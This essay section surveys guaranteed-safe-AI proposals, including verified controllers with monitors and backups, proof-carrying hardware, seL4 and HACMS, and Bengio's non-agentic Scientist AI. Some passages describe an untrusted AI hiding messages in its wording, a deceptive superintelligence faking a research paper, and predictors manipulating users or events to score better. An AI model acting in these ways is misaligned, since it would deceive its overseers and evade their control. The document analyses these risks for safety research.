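The specification allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching Over within 24 hours. An AI offers a certificate that consists of four scores and an allowance. To avoid long decimals, the scores are in millionths: Cool is 0, Warm is 100, Hot is 10,100 and Over is 1,000,000. The average score may rise by at most 10 an hour. The checker works out the average score an hour later from each state:

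- From Cool, it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the most allowed is 0 + 10 = 10.
- From Warm, it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,100 = 110, and the most allowed is 100 + 10 = 110.
- From Hot, it is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099, and the most allowed is 10,100 + 10 = 10,110.

Over is permanent, so its score cannot rise. Every inequality holds, and the checker accepts the certificate. If the battery starts the day Cool, its average score after 24 hours is at most 24 × 10 = 240 millionths, so its chance of overheating is at most 0.00024, about a quarter of the limit. Calculating the probability hour by hour gives about 0.00022, so the shortcut loses little accuracy.

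The bound depends on the starting state. From Warm, it is 100 + 240 = 340 millionths, which is still acceptable. From Hot, it is 10,340 millionths, or slightly over 1%, so the guarantee covers only days that begin below 40°C.

Now suppose the AI proposes a more profitable controller that keeps the battery at half power when it is Hot, which raises the hourly chance of going from Hot to Over from 0.01 to 0.1. The chance of overheating during a day that starts Cool becomes about 0.0022, more than twice the limit. Because the controller exceeds the limit in the model, no valid certificate can exist, so even a more intelligent AI could not find one.

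The method can also allow for uncertainty about the model. Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of going from Warm to Hot is between 1% and 2%, and that any increase in it reduces the chance of staying Warm by the same amount. The original certificate fails at 2%, because the average score from Warm would be 0.08 × 100 + 0.02 × 10,100 = 210, above the allowed 110. But a certificate with scores of 0, 200, 10,200 and 1,000,000 and an allowance of 20 works for the whole range. The bound for a day that starts Cool doubles to 480 millionths, which is still within the limit.

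A controller that never used the battery would pass the safety check even more easily. In his thesis, Dalrymple therefore asks modellers to specify what counts as success as well as what counts as safe. Real batteries have a continuous range of temperatures and many other variables, so a verifier could not check the states one at a time. It would have to divide them into a finite number of regions and prove that the inequalities hold throughout each region.

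### How a gatekeeper would run the system

The certificate is one part of a longer workflow in Dalrymple's thesis:

1. People and AI models write the world model and the specification together. One copy of a general-purpose AI might help people discuss which risks they accept, while others extract equations from scientific papers or data. People review every change.
2. Another copy becomes the controller. Developers train it by a form of reinforcement learning that favours controllers that are easy to verify. If the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, they can add that situation to the training.
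3. An AI searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification in the world model.
4. A small checker, whose own code people have proved correct, accepts or rejects the certificate.
5. If the checker accepts it, the people affected weigh the remaining risk against the expected benefits. The gatekeeper lets the controller act only if they approve.
6. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and a simple backup controller takes over if they disagree.

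The AIs in the first step would be limited to roughly human ability, while the controller and the proof-searching AI could be strongly superhuman. This division seems sensible because a proof with a mistake in it will fail the check, but people have to notice mistakes in the world model themselves, which would be harder if a much more intelligent system had written it.

In the battery example, the monitor might detect a temperature jump from Cool to Hot within an hour. The model gives this a probability of zero, so something must be wrong, perhaps a broken fan or a faulty thermometer. The backup could disconnect the battery and turn on the remaining fans. Its safety has to depend on fewer assumptions than the main controller's, because the main controller's model has just failed. In the 2024 paper's example of a self-driving car, the backup has a smaller set of safety rules and a model with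 weaker assumptions. Switching off immediately may not be safe, since a car on a motorway has to pull over first.

A more elaborate arrangement checks, before each action, whether the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or does not finish in time, the backup takes over immediately. This is safe because the check on the previous action already showed that the backup could recover from the present state. The system is therefore safe by induction, since it starts in a recoverable state and each approved action leads to another one. The main controller can be an unverified neural network because it can take only approved actions. However, the checks must run in real time, which is hard with a detailed world model.

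Developers can also make verification easier by approving a system for a limited period. When the period ends, the system must pass verification again or move to a safe state. But small risks add up over many renewals. The first battery certificate allows a risk of 10 in a million per hour, which is 0.024% a day but could come to nearly 9% over a year of 8,760 hours. A society worried about catastrophe would therefore have to set its risk limit for the whole time it expects to use a system.

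Ammann keeps much of this structure and describes certifying the controller, monitor and backup together as one system. But Ammann thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely.

### The Open Agency Architecture

The gatekeeper developed from a more ambitious plan that Dalrymple published in December 2022 under his online name (davidad (2022), in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*). He wanted an AI powerful enough to end the "acute risk period", in which someone might build a catastrophically dangerous AI, without creating a worse danger.

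The plan separates jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do. Some AI services build a model of the world from scientific data, and others help people state what they want in the language of that model. A planning system then looks for policies that do well in the model, and a deployed system carries out the chosen policy. Dalrymple pointed to MuZero, a game-playing AI that learns a model of a game and plans with it, as evidence that separating these jobs need not make a system weak. But Dalrymple's plan depends on people understanding the model, and MuZero's developers did not train its model to be understandable to people.

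Some services would also look for errors in the world model by generating events that it allows but that would surprise a scientist. Others would generate outcomes that satisfy everyone's stated wishes but that people would probably hate. A verified simulator would search for ways a proposed policy could go wrong. A bargaining procedure would then choose a policy for several parties with different aims, and their representatives would vote on whether to use it. The deployed system would give short, limited tasks to other AIs.

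Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposes a similar separation for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, with different roles for planning, deciding, doing the work and auditing it. It does not specify which systems fill these roles.

Dalrymple's plan rests on several hypotheses. People must be able to understand a sufficiently accurate world model and identify a set of conditions that makes human survival very likely. AI must be able to help prove that a policy meets those conditions without being able to corrupt the proof checker. Time limits must keep the system from locking the world into one permanent course. Dalrymple found these hypotheses plausible and expected people to discover any false ones before deployment. A missing proof is easy to notice, but a subtle error in the world model might not be, because a proof based on that model can still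 be valid.

One objection is that the world model would have to contain every undiscovered security flaw in every computer the AI might use. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's explanation of the plan, suggested that training could instead penalise any action that the model could not confidently rule out as an attack. The AI would then learn to take simpler actions that are easier to verify. This is safer than trying to list all the flaws, but it might also prohibit many useful actions. The commenter thought it was an open question how much such a system could be asked to do.

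Dalrymple has since written that his ARIA thesis makes most of the 2022 draft outdated. The thesis uses many of the same parts but begins with narrow tasks such as balancing a power grid or planning clinical trials.

### Proof-carrying code and hardware that checks it

A gatekeeper gives no protection from someone who runs an AI without one. To address this, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building the check into computer chips.

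Their starting point is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it will meet a given specification when run. The computer scientist George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for fairly simple properties, such as type safety, which roughly means that a program never mistakes one kind of data for another. The computer checks the proof before running the program, so the computer's owner does not have to trust the programmer.

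Provably compliant hardware, such as a graphics chip, would refuse to run any program without a valid proof that it meets the hardware's safety rules. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to other machines through "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks a set of rules before allowing a physical action. Higher-level contracts would control how people could change the rules, for instance by voting. A terrorist group that wanted to use AI to make and spread a virus would need safety proofs to design the virus, run AI on the chips, synthesise the DNA and fly drones to spread it. A single sound check could stop the attack, even if the others failed.

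Dalrymple would train a neural network until someone could verify it, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful deployed systems would not be neural networks. AI would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that other kinds of program could do the same work just as efficiently once the learning is over. That may be true of a sorting algorithm, but it is much less obvious for a language model, whose abilities may depend on billions of small regularities with no compact description. They do not demonstrate the method at the scale of a language model. They also admit that an AI able to turn all its knowledge into code might already have to be as capable as a human, in which case the method could arrive too late. The alternative is to have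 a second AI study the first one's network and extract the code.

Tegmark and Omohundro think that only proof can protect people from a superintelligent adversary. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This argument shows that a violation exists, but not that an adversary could find it in practice. For example, anyone could read an encrypted message by guessing its key, but encryption is still useful because a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A proof of safety may also exist but be too long for anyone to find.

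In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark said he wanted harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, a stronger aim than limiting its probability. This requires the chips to resist attack. An attacker with physical access could cut a chip open or interfere with its power supply, so the proposal includes sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's cryptographic keys. The attacker could then destroy the chip but not take control of it. However, someone could set off the sensors on purpose to disable important equipment. Proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack is one of the open problems that Tegmark and Omohundro list.

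## Whether a mathematical guarantee holds in the real world

The certificate for the battery proves that a day starting Cool carries at most a 0.024% risk of overheating, provided the world model is accurate. Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that such proofs are possible but doubt the models behind them. A model may leave out something important or need measurements that nobody can make. "Harm" may have no formal definition, and real machines may not behave as a proof assumes. Premise 3 depends on how well the approach can answer these objections, because a government that ends a halt needs to know how a system will affect people as well as how it would behave in a model.

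### Why errors in the model dominate

Suppose someone proves that an AI system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in its world model. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that could allow a disaster. The proof puts no limit on the risk in that case, so a cautious government would have to treat disaster as certain if the model is wrong:

P(disaster) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001

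The overall bound is about 1%, or 10,000 times the risk given in the proof. Lowering the proved risk to one in a billion would leave the bound at about 1%, but lowering the chance of a dangerous error in the model to 0.1% would reduce the bound almost tenfold.

The true risk could be much lower, since many errors would never lead to a disaster. But an AI that searches for the best-scoring plan tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic. If the battery model underestimates how much heat one power setting produces, that setting will look safe and profitable, and the controller will probably use it often.

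It would also be hard to show that the chance of a dangerous error is as low as 1%. If engineers had built 300 similar models and none had contained such an error, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. To support a rate of one in a million, they would need about three million models. Nobody has a record like that for a new kind of model, so this part of the calculation will usually rely on expert judgement, however rigorous the proof.

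### Making model errors rarer and less harmful

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replies at length to Andrew Dickson, who argues that any guarantee will apply only to a simplified and uncertain model of the world. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance Mars mission. Engineers proved that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but nobody proved that the lander would reach the ground safely. A defective transistor could still have stopped the computer.

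Ammann agrees that no model is perfect, but points out that a model can be true without being exact. A prediction that a battery will reach 43.2°C this afternoon is almost certainly wrong, but a prediction that it will stay below 50°C may well be right. A proof that relies only on the second prediction holds for any temperature below 50°C.

Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. Its developers modeled the soft rubber of the bat as three extra springs, and the model was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But nobody proved a limit on how much the springs could differ from real rubber, and a lost point does no harm, so the robot is fairly weak evidence that rough models can support a safety guarantee.

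Modellers who are unsure which model is right can require the proof to hold for a set of them, as the battery engineers did when they knew only that the hourly chance of going from Warm to Hot was between 1% and 2%. The guarantee then fails only if the true model is outside the set. But fewer controllers pass such a test. If the engineers had to allow for any chance up to 10%, the daily risk at the top of the range would be about 0.2%, twice the limit. They would have to reject the controller even if the true chance was 1% and the controller met the limit.

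A monitor that switches to a backup controller when the model's predictions fail would reduce the risk further. If it caught 90% of dangerous errors in time, the 1% bound would fall to about 0.1%. But it can catch only errors that show up in its measurements before the damage is done, so it is more useful for an overheating battery than for a virus that someone has already released.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took shape, doubts that anyone can build a model that is both conservative and informative enough to prove anything useful. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also thought monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. The objection about monitoring is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but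 not a good reason to reject the method, because a monitor can catch some of the cases in which the proof's assumptions fail.

Ammann's other main reply is to choose suitable problems. The approach works best in areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and Ammann does not think it promising for chatbots. Many narrow systems could still be widely useful together, but their risks would also add up. If 100 systems had separate world models, each with an independent 1% chance of a dangerous error, there would be a 63% chance that at least one contained such an error.

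Ammann also limits the approach to AI that is too dangerous to use directly but cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. An AI that could do so might find an effect that its world model leaves out. A superintelligence might well have this ability, so even a successful version of the approach might not make superintelligence safe.

### Measuring the world and defining harm

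Dickson argues that a model of the physical world also needs detailed data about its starting conditions. Getting that data for the human body looks hopeless. When scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann replies that exact predictions require complete data, but that bounds often don't. Suppose the battery's thermometer can be wrong by up to 2°C. The battery's guarantee covers only days that begin below 40°C, so the operator can rely on it whenever the thermometer reads below 38°C. The battery will stand idle on some days that the guarantee would have covered, but the guarantee will hold despite the measurement error.

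Conservative models work less well when small errors grow quickly. If an error of 0.01°C doubled every hour, it would exceed 10°C after ten hours, and the model would soon have to allow for almost any temperature. Ammann therefore excludes problems dominated by this kind of chaotic behaviour.

Defining harm may be even harder. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that the usual approach to safety by design needs a formula that equals 1 if a harmful event happens and 0 otherwise. He considers such a formula "essentially impossible" in areas that involve people and society, and would describe harm in ordinary language instead. His doubt carries some weight because he co-wrote the 2024 framework.

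*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, and suggests checking a system against several specifications at once. This helps only where one specification covers something another misses. Ammann proposes specifying which states a particular system must avoid, without trying to capture everything people value. For example, an engineer can specify the highest safe temperature for a battery without a theory of human welfare.

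That seems a good answer for batteries. For a more general system, someone still has to decide which states to prohibit, and omitting one has the same effect as an error in the world model.

### What verified systems have achieved

The best-known verified program of substantial size is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the whole machine, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. A microkernel keeps this core as small as possible. In 2009 seL4's developers at the Australian research centre NICTA proved that its C code does only what a high-level specification allows, even when malicious programs run on top of it. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel will never crash, freeze while handling a request or let an attacker insert code into it.

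*seL4* describes a proof in two stages. The developers first showed that a detailed design matched the specification, and then that the C code matched the design. In each stage, they proved that every step the more detailed version could take corresponded to a step the more abstract version allowed. The second stage uncovered 160 bugs, of which testing and other methods had found only 16. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. This is strong evidence that proofs find faults that ordinary methods miss.

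The work took a great deal of labour:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| C code in the kernel | 8,700 lines |
| C code covered by the proof | 7,500 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| All work on the proof | about 20 person-years |
| Part of that specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Expected effort for a similar proof of a new kernel | 6 person-years |

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the total at about 25 person-years, including design and programming. Changes could also take a lot of work. One new feature added less than 5% to the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. At 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, a million lines would take almost 1,500 person-years. These figures are for people writing proofs by hand, and AI should reduce the work considerably.

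The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of low-level assembly code were correct. The seL4 project has since removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, and has proved that the specification implies strong security properties. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining gaps. For example, some devices can write directly to memory, and the proof assumes that they do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing, though an attacker can sometimes work out a secret from how long a computation takes. Because the developers state this omission, engineers can look for other protection.

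DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 to protect whole vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The programme first gave a "Red Team" of professional hackers six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, *The HACMS program*, 2017). The hackers took over a small quadcopter in flight. According to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, the hackers also needed no more than an hour to break into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

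Researchers and Boeing engineers then rebuilt much of the software in three 18-month phases. Each aircraft had one computer for flying and another for communication and the camera. On the second computer, seL4 separated the programs and let them exchange data only along approved paths. The team also rewrote important programs in a language that prevents many common memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter would ignore any unauthenticated or malformed message, and that any valid message that reached it would eventually take effect.

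The Red Team had the design documents, source code and finished programs, but no physical access. It found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts. DARPA then gave the team control of the helicopter's camera software. The team could not get from there into anything else, even during a flight with two test pilots on board, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). The air-vehicle project cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

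DARPA overstates what a proof of this kind shows when it suggests that nobody can hack the software. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that had no formal proof, and most of the tool that assembled the final software had none either. An attacker could still jam the radio or steal an authorised user's identity. The proofs also covered only software and messages, so they did not show that the helicopter would stay in the air.

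The helicopter that the Red Team hacked within an hour supports, at least for software, Omohundro's argument that capable attackers will find the weaknesses in systems without a proof of safety. But even if a proof is necessary for safety, it may not be sufficient. HACMS is good evidence that verification can protect a computer from hackers, but much weaker evidence that it can protect people from an AI whose instructions the computer accepts as valid.

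### From encryption to advice for a government

Encryption is the easiest case, because a published standard specifies the correct output for every key and message. A programmer can prove that a cryptographic routine always produces that output and reads only the memory it should. That memory restriction would have prevented Heartbleed, a missing check in the OpenSSL library that let attackers steal secret keys. The world model only has to describe a programming language and a processor. The proof wouldn't show that the cipher is unbreakable or that the routine leaks no secret information through its timing, but engineers can list these gaps and study them separately.

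A power grid is harder. Its physics is well understood, and engineers can state limits on voltage, frequency and the load on each line, but they must also decide which failures to include. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 ways for one line to fail, 499,500 ways for two to fail together, and about 166 million for three. A proof might cover the first two groups and still miss a storm that brings down ten lines. A bound on blackouts seems achievable if people accept that it covers only a clear list of events.

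Security is an easier target than the grid as a whole. Since November 2025, ARIA has extended Safeguarded AI from the control of physical systems to software and hardware. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration, a verified firewall for infrastructure that now communicates over the open internet. He said that AI was advancing faster than expected and that work on information technology gives quicker feedback. Verifying the firewall would be more like verifying the seL4 microkernel than proving that a grid is safe.

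With DNA orders, much depends on what someone tries to prove. A laboratory might want to know whether a new sequence could help a virus infect people. Ammann suggests comparing each protein that the virus could make with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. This check would avoid simulating a whole body. It would be deliberately overcautious, since it would also flag some useful gene therapies. Ammann would allow a flagged sequence only if scientists had an antibody that could neutralise the protein.

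In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that proofs about DNA safety would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That may be too pessimistic about the narrower test, but the test would still require predicting every relevant interaction between proteins, which is very hard. It would also miss other kinds of harm, such as a gene that lets ordinary bacteria produce a toxin.

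Omohundro proposes a much simpler scheme, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. The proof would then only have to cover comparing strings of letters and protecting the machine from tampering, not biology. The board could still approve a dangerous sequence, and a customer might assemble one from permitted fragments. The list would also hold back research, because there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of just 100 letters and scientists often want one that nobody has made before.

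Suppose a government asks an AI whether to send its navy into a disputed strait. The model would have to cover how ministers would interpret the advice and how a few foreign leaders would react. Ammann says the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people, whose choices do not average out the way household demand for electricity does. A conservative model would have to allow for rivals doing almost anything, including starting a war, so perhaps no advice would pass verification. The specification would be no easier to write, since people disagree about how many deaths would justify keeping the strait open.

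One way to avoid modelling people is to limit how much an AI can tell them. An untrusted AI might hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can choose only whether to give it. That choice conveys at most one bit, while a choice among 1,000 correct answers could convey about ten. A commenter on Ammann's post suggested assuming that people can safely receive some fixed number of bits, but nobody knows the number. A one-page memo can be worded in so many ways that the wording alone could carry thousands of bits.

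Developers could still prove useful things about an AI adviser, such as that it has no network connection or that its budget adds up, but these proofs would not show that its advice was safe to follow. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to well-understood, closed problems to argue that guarantees are feasible, and to powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. The four cases largely support that complaint. Ammann's best reply is that narrow guarantees are valuable anyway, because secure software and infrastructure would leave a hostile person or AI with fewer ways to cause a disaster. Governments could use a halt to build these defences, but they would still lack a proof that a general-purpose AI was safe to release.

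## What makes an AI system non-agentic

Bengio's Scientist AI is a different route to premise 3. Its designers want a general-purpose system that people can trust because it has no goals, without having to prove what its actions will do to the world. To judge whether they could succeed, we need to know what it means for a machine to have a goal.

### Three pillars of agency

LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe three "pillars" that it rests on:

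- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, but a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the world to others, and to favour behaviour that leads to them.
- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. The Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent, so its safety has to come from the other two. The design aims to remove goal-directedness but only limits affordances. It cannot remove them entirely, because even a probability affects the world once somebody acts on it.

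An earlier paper by Bengio and others, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that an AI needs all three pillars to escape human control, so removing one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters, and limiting a second would serve as a backup. The paper describes eliminating goal-directedness, while Fornasiere and colleagues write more cautiously of limiting it. Their caution seems right, because training only approximates what designers intend.

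A goal-directed system, on this account, favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine does this because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to give accurate probabilities does not. Suppose that, on the available evidence, the chance of rain is *p*, and the program reports *q*. The usual training penalty is, on average,

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

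which is smallest when *q* = *p*. If the developer doubles the penalty for missing rain, the first term doubles and the best report becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The program would then report a 20% chance of rain as 33%. Fornasiere and colleagues count this as a preference, though it is a harmless one, because nothing in the training rewards the program for making it rain.

Preferences are dangerous when they are about what the system's answers will cause. A non-agentic system's answers should therefore not depend on which of their effects anyone considers good or bad. The matching property of training is consequence invariance, which means that training must never favour a predictor because of what its predictions cause. Developers can check a training procedure for this property much more easily than they can check a finished network for preferences. But a network could still acquire a goal that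 nobody rewarded, so checking the training procedure does not establish that the network has no dangerous preferences.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that no exact test of agency can exist without further assumptions, because goals can explain the behaviour of any system that turns inputs into outputs. Even a rock could be described as having the goal of rolling down a hill. A common remedy, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to ask whether describing a system as having goals helps anyone understand it. This makes agency partly a matter of judgement. That is less of a problem for consequence invariance, since an inspector can find out whether a training signal depended on a prediction's effects without deciding what goals the network has.

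### Similar ideas

Several better-known kinds of AI overlap with non-agentic AI, but each restricts something slightly different.

| System | What it can do | Goal-directed? | Range of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Output protein shapes | No | One task |
| AlphaGo | Play moves on a board | Yes | One game |
| Google Maps | Display routes | Only in searching for good routes | One task |
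| Oracle | Answer questions | The term leaves this open | General |
| Drexler's AI services | Whatever each service needs | Some are, within set tasks | Broad in combination |
| Chatbot without tools, after reinforcement learning | Write text | To some degree | General |
| Scientist AI's Predictor | Give probabilities | Designed not to be | General |

Narrow AI limits the third pillar, intelligence, to one field, but it can still be agentic. AlphaFold is non-agentic, while AlphaGo and self-driving cars are agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that narrow agents might be safe to operate if their abilities were limited enough, but warns that several with complementary skills could work together against people.

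"Tool AI" can mean a system that recommends plans or one that only makes predictions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularised the term in 2012 in a critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. His example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. It shows the driver a route and leaves the decision to them. However, a planning tool still searches for whatever would best achieve a goal if the user followed its advice. This hardly matters for a route, but a plan for winning a war could contain steps the user does not understand. A pure predictor would only estimate how likely a given plan was to work.

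Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" more broadly in *Keep the Future Human*, where it could include a highly autonomous program with a narrow job.

An oracle, a term popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that only answers questions. This limits what the system can do, but it may still have goals. Much of the early work on oracles was about how to contain a superintelligence that might already be hostile. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead propose training the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

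Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, which would divide the work of a superintelligence among many specialised systems. Some could be agents, but each would have a bounded task, and none would need long-term goals of its own. Safety would depend on how people divided and connected the services.

A chatbot without tools may still be agentic, even if it looks like an oracle. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to seek approval, and persuasion gives it a powerful way to affect the world if millions of people read what it writes.

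### Predicting people who have goals

A weather model is easy to classify as non-agentic because it predicts storms without favouring any of them. A language model trained only to predict text is harder to classify. Fornasiere and colleagues say it has no goal as a predictor of its training text, but the people who wrote that text had goals.

Suppose a network is given the start of a con artist's email. Used as a predictor, it could assign a 90% chance that the next sentence will ask for bank details. A chatbot built on the same network would write that sentence, and if another program sent the email, the victim would face much the same fraud as if a person had written it. The chatbot would behave like an agent because it was imitating one, even though no one trained the network to steal money.

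Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, examine how people might use such a predictor safely by carefully choosing the text or situation it has to continue. They found that asking for too much is dangerous. Suppose a user asks for a brilliant research paper that human scientists would have only a 0.1% chance of producing this year. Suppose the model also gives a 1% chance that a deceptive superintelligence already exists and would fake the paper. Given that the paper exists, the probability that the AI wrote it is

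0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%

The model would then probably write what it expects a hostile AI to write. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that using predictors this way stops being safe around the limit of what any group of humans could produce. The Scientist AI is meant to avoid the problem by estimating whether a statement is true, instead of continuing a document as its most likely author would.

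### Predictors that gain from changing the world

A system that only answers questions can still be an agent if training rewards it for accuracy over the coming years. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that such a system could do well by making the world more predictable. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests that it might also manipulate users into asking easy questions.

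The gain could be large. With natural logarithms in the formula above, even a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of about 0.67 if each event has a 60% chance of happening. If the system could steer people towards events that were 99% certain, its penalty would fall to about 0.06. Hubinger and colleagues note that very predictable worlds are not usually good ones, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

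The usual remedy is to make the predictor "myopic", so that training scores each answer separately and gives no credit for making later questions easier. A myopic predictor would have no incentive to turn the world into a giant computer to improve its forecasts. But this does not fully solve the problem, because a single forecast can change the event it predicts.

### Forecasts that change the result

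An election forecast can do this. Suppose donors watch the published probability that a candidate will win:

| Published forecast | What donors do | Actual chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Give up on the candidate | 20% |
| 40–60% | Wait | 50% |
| Above 60% | Give more money | 80% |

Forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% would each be correct if published. If a predictor could choose among them and its score depended on the result, it would do worst by publishing 50%, with an average penalty of about 0.69 compared with 0.50 for either of the others. It would therefore gain by making the race less close. Since 20% and 80% have the same penalty, even a slight preference for one candidate could decide which of the two it published.

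Less capable models already influence what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews research on such effects and warns that self-fulfilling predictions can entrench bias against marginalised groups.

One solution is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this "counterfactual oracle" in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The system occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and training uses only those cases. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows that this removes the incentive to manipulate people, because what happens after people read an answer no longer affects the oracle's reward.

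Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea on forecasts of the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose a company would have made $100 million. An ideal counterfactual oracle would forecast $100 million, but publishing that forecast would raise the profit to $130 million. The only forecast that would come true after publication is $175 million, because 70 + 0.6 × 175 = 175.

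Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, one where nobody reads the answer, since anyone who asks the question intends to read it. This is a good objection when investors ask the question, but a weaker one when people ask for warnings, because they usually want to know what will go wrong if they do nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the similar point that a forecast of a future danger should ideally cause people to prevent it.

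Hubinger and colleagues also argue that people would rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model told to assume that they had might base its predictions on a strange explanation, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. Hiding the model's answer from people might also fail to remove its influence, because other AI systems could predict the answer and act on it.

LawZero's solution is to include the publication of the forecast in the question. The Predictor estimates the chance of the event if the system were to publish 20%, then if it were to publish 50%, and so on. In the notation of Bengio and colleagues, a forecast *q* of an event *y*, given information *x*, is consistent if

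*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*))

where *Q* is the Predictor's estimate. The "do" means that the Predictor treats *q* as a number that someone has set from outside. If it treated *q* as evidence instead, a published forecast of 80% might lead it to infer that the candidate already had good polls. Setting the number from outside can change the Predictor's beliefs about the future, but not about the past.

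The Predictor can give a single answer for each value of *q*, but several values may satisfy the equation, as in the election example. At least one value will satisfy it if the actual probability changes continuously with the forecast. The actual probability cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. According to Heitzig, economists proved more general results in 1954.

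If people's behaviour changes abruptly in response to a forecast, there may be no consistent forecast. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home when the forecast is 50% or more, which cuts the chance of winning to 30%, but otherwise turn out and raise it to 70%. Every published forecast is then wrong, and the best one, 50%, is wrong by 20 percentage points.

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among consistent forecasts to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the Predictor. The scaffold would follow written rules that people could audit, such as choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. That rule still builds in a goal, but people can see what it is.

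Heitzig would report a range rather than choose a single number. In one example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed. The chance is 40% without a forecast, but a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would be accurate if the founder heard it. Heitzig's narrowest rule gives a range from 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because repeatedly revising a forecast that starts at 40% would lead down to 10%. A more even-handed rule includes all three forecasts, but its range of 10% to 90% would be little use to the founder. Someone also has to choose between the rules, though they can do so before anyone asks a question.

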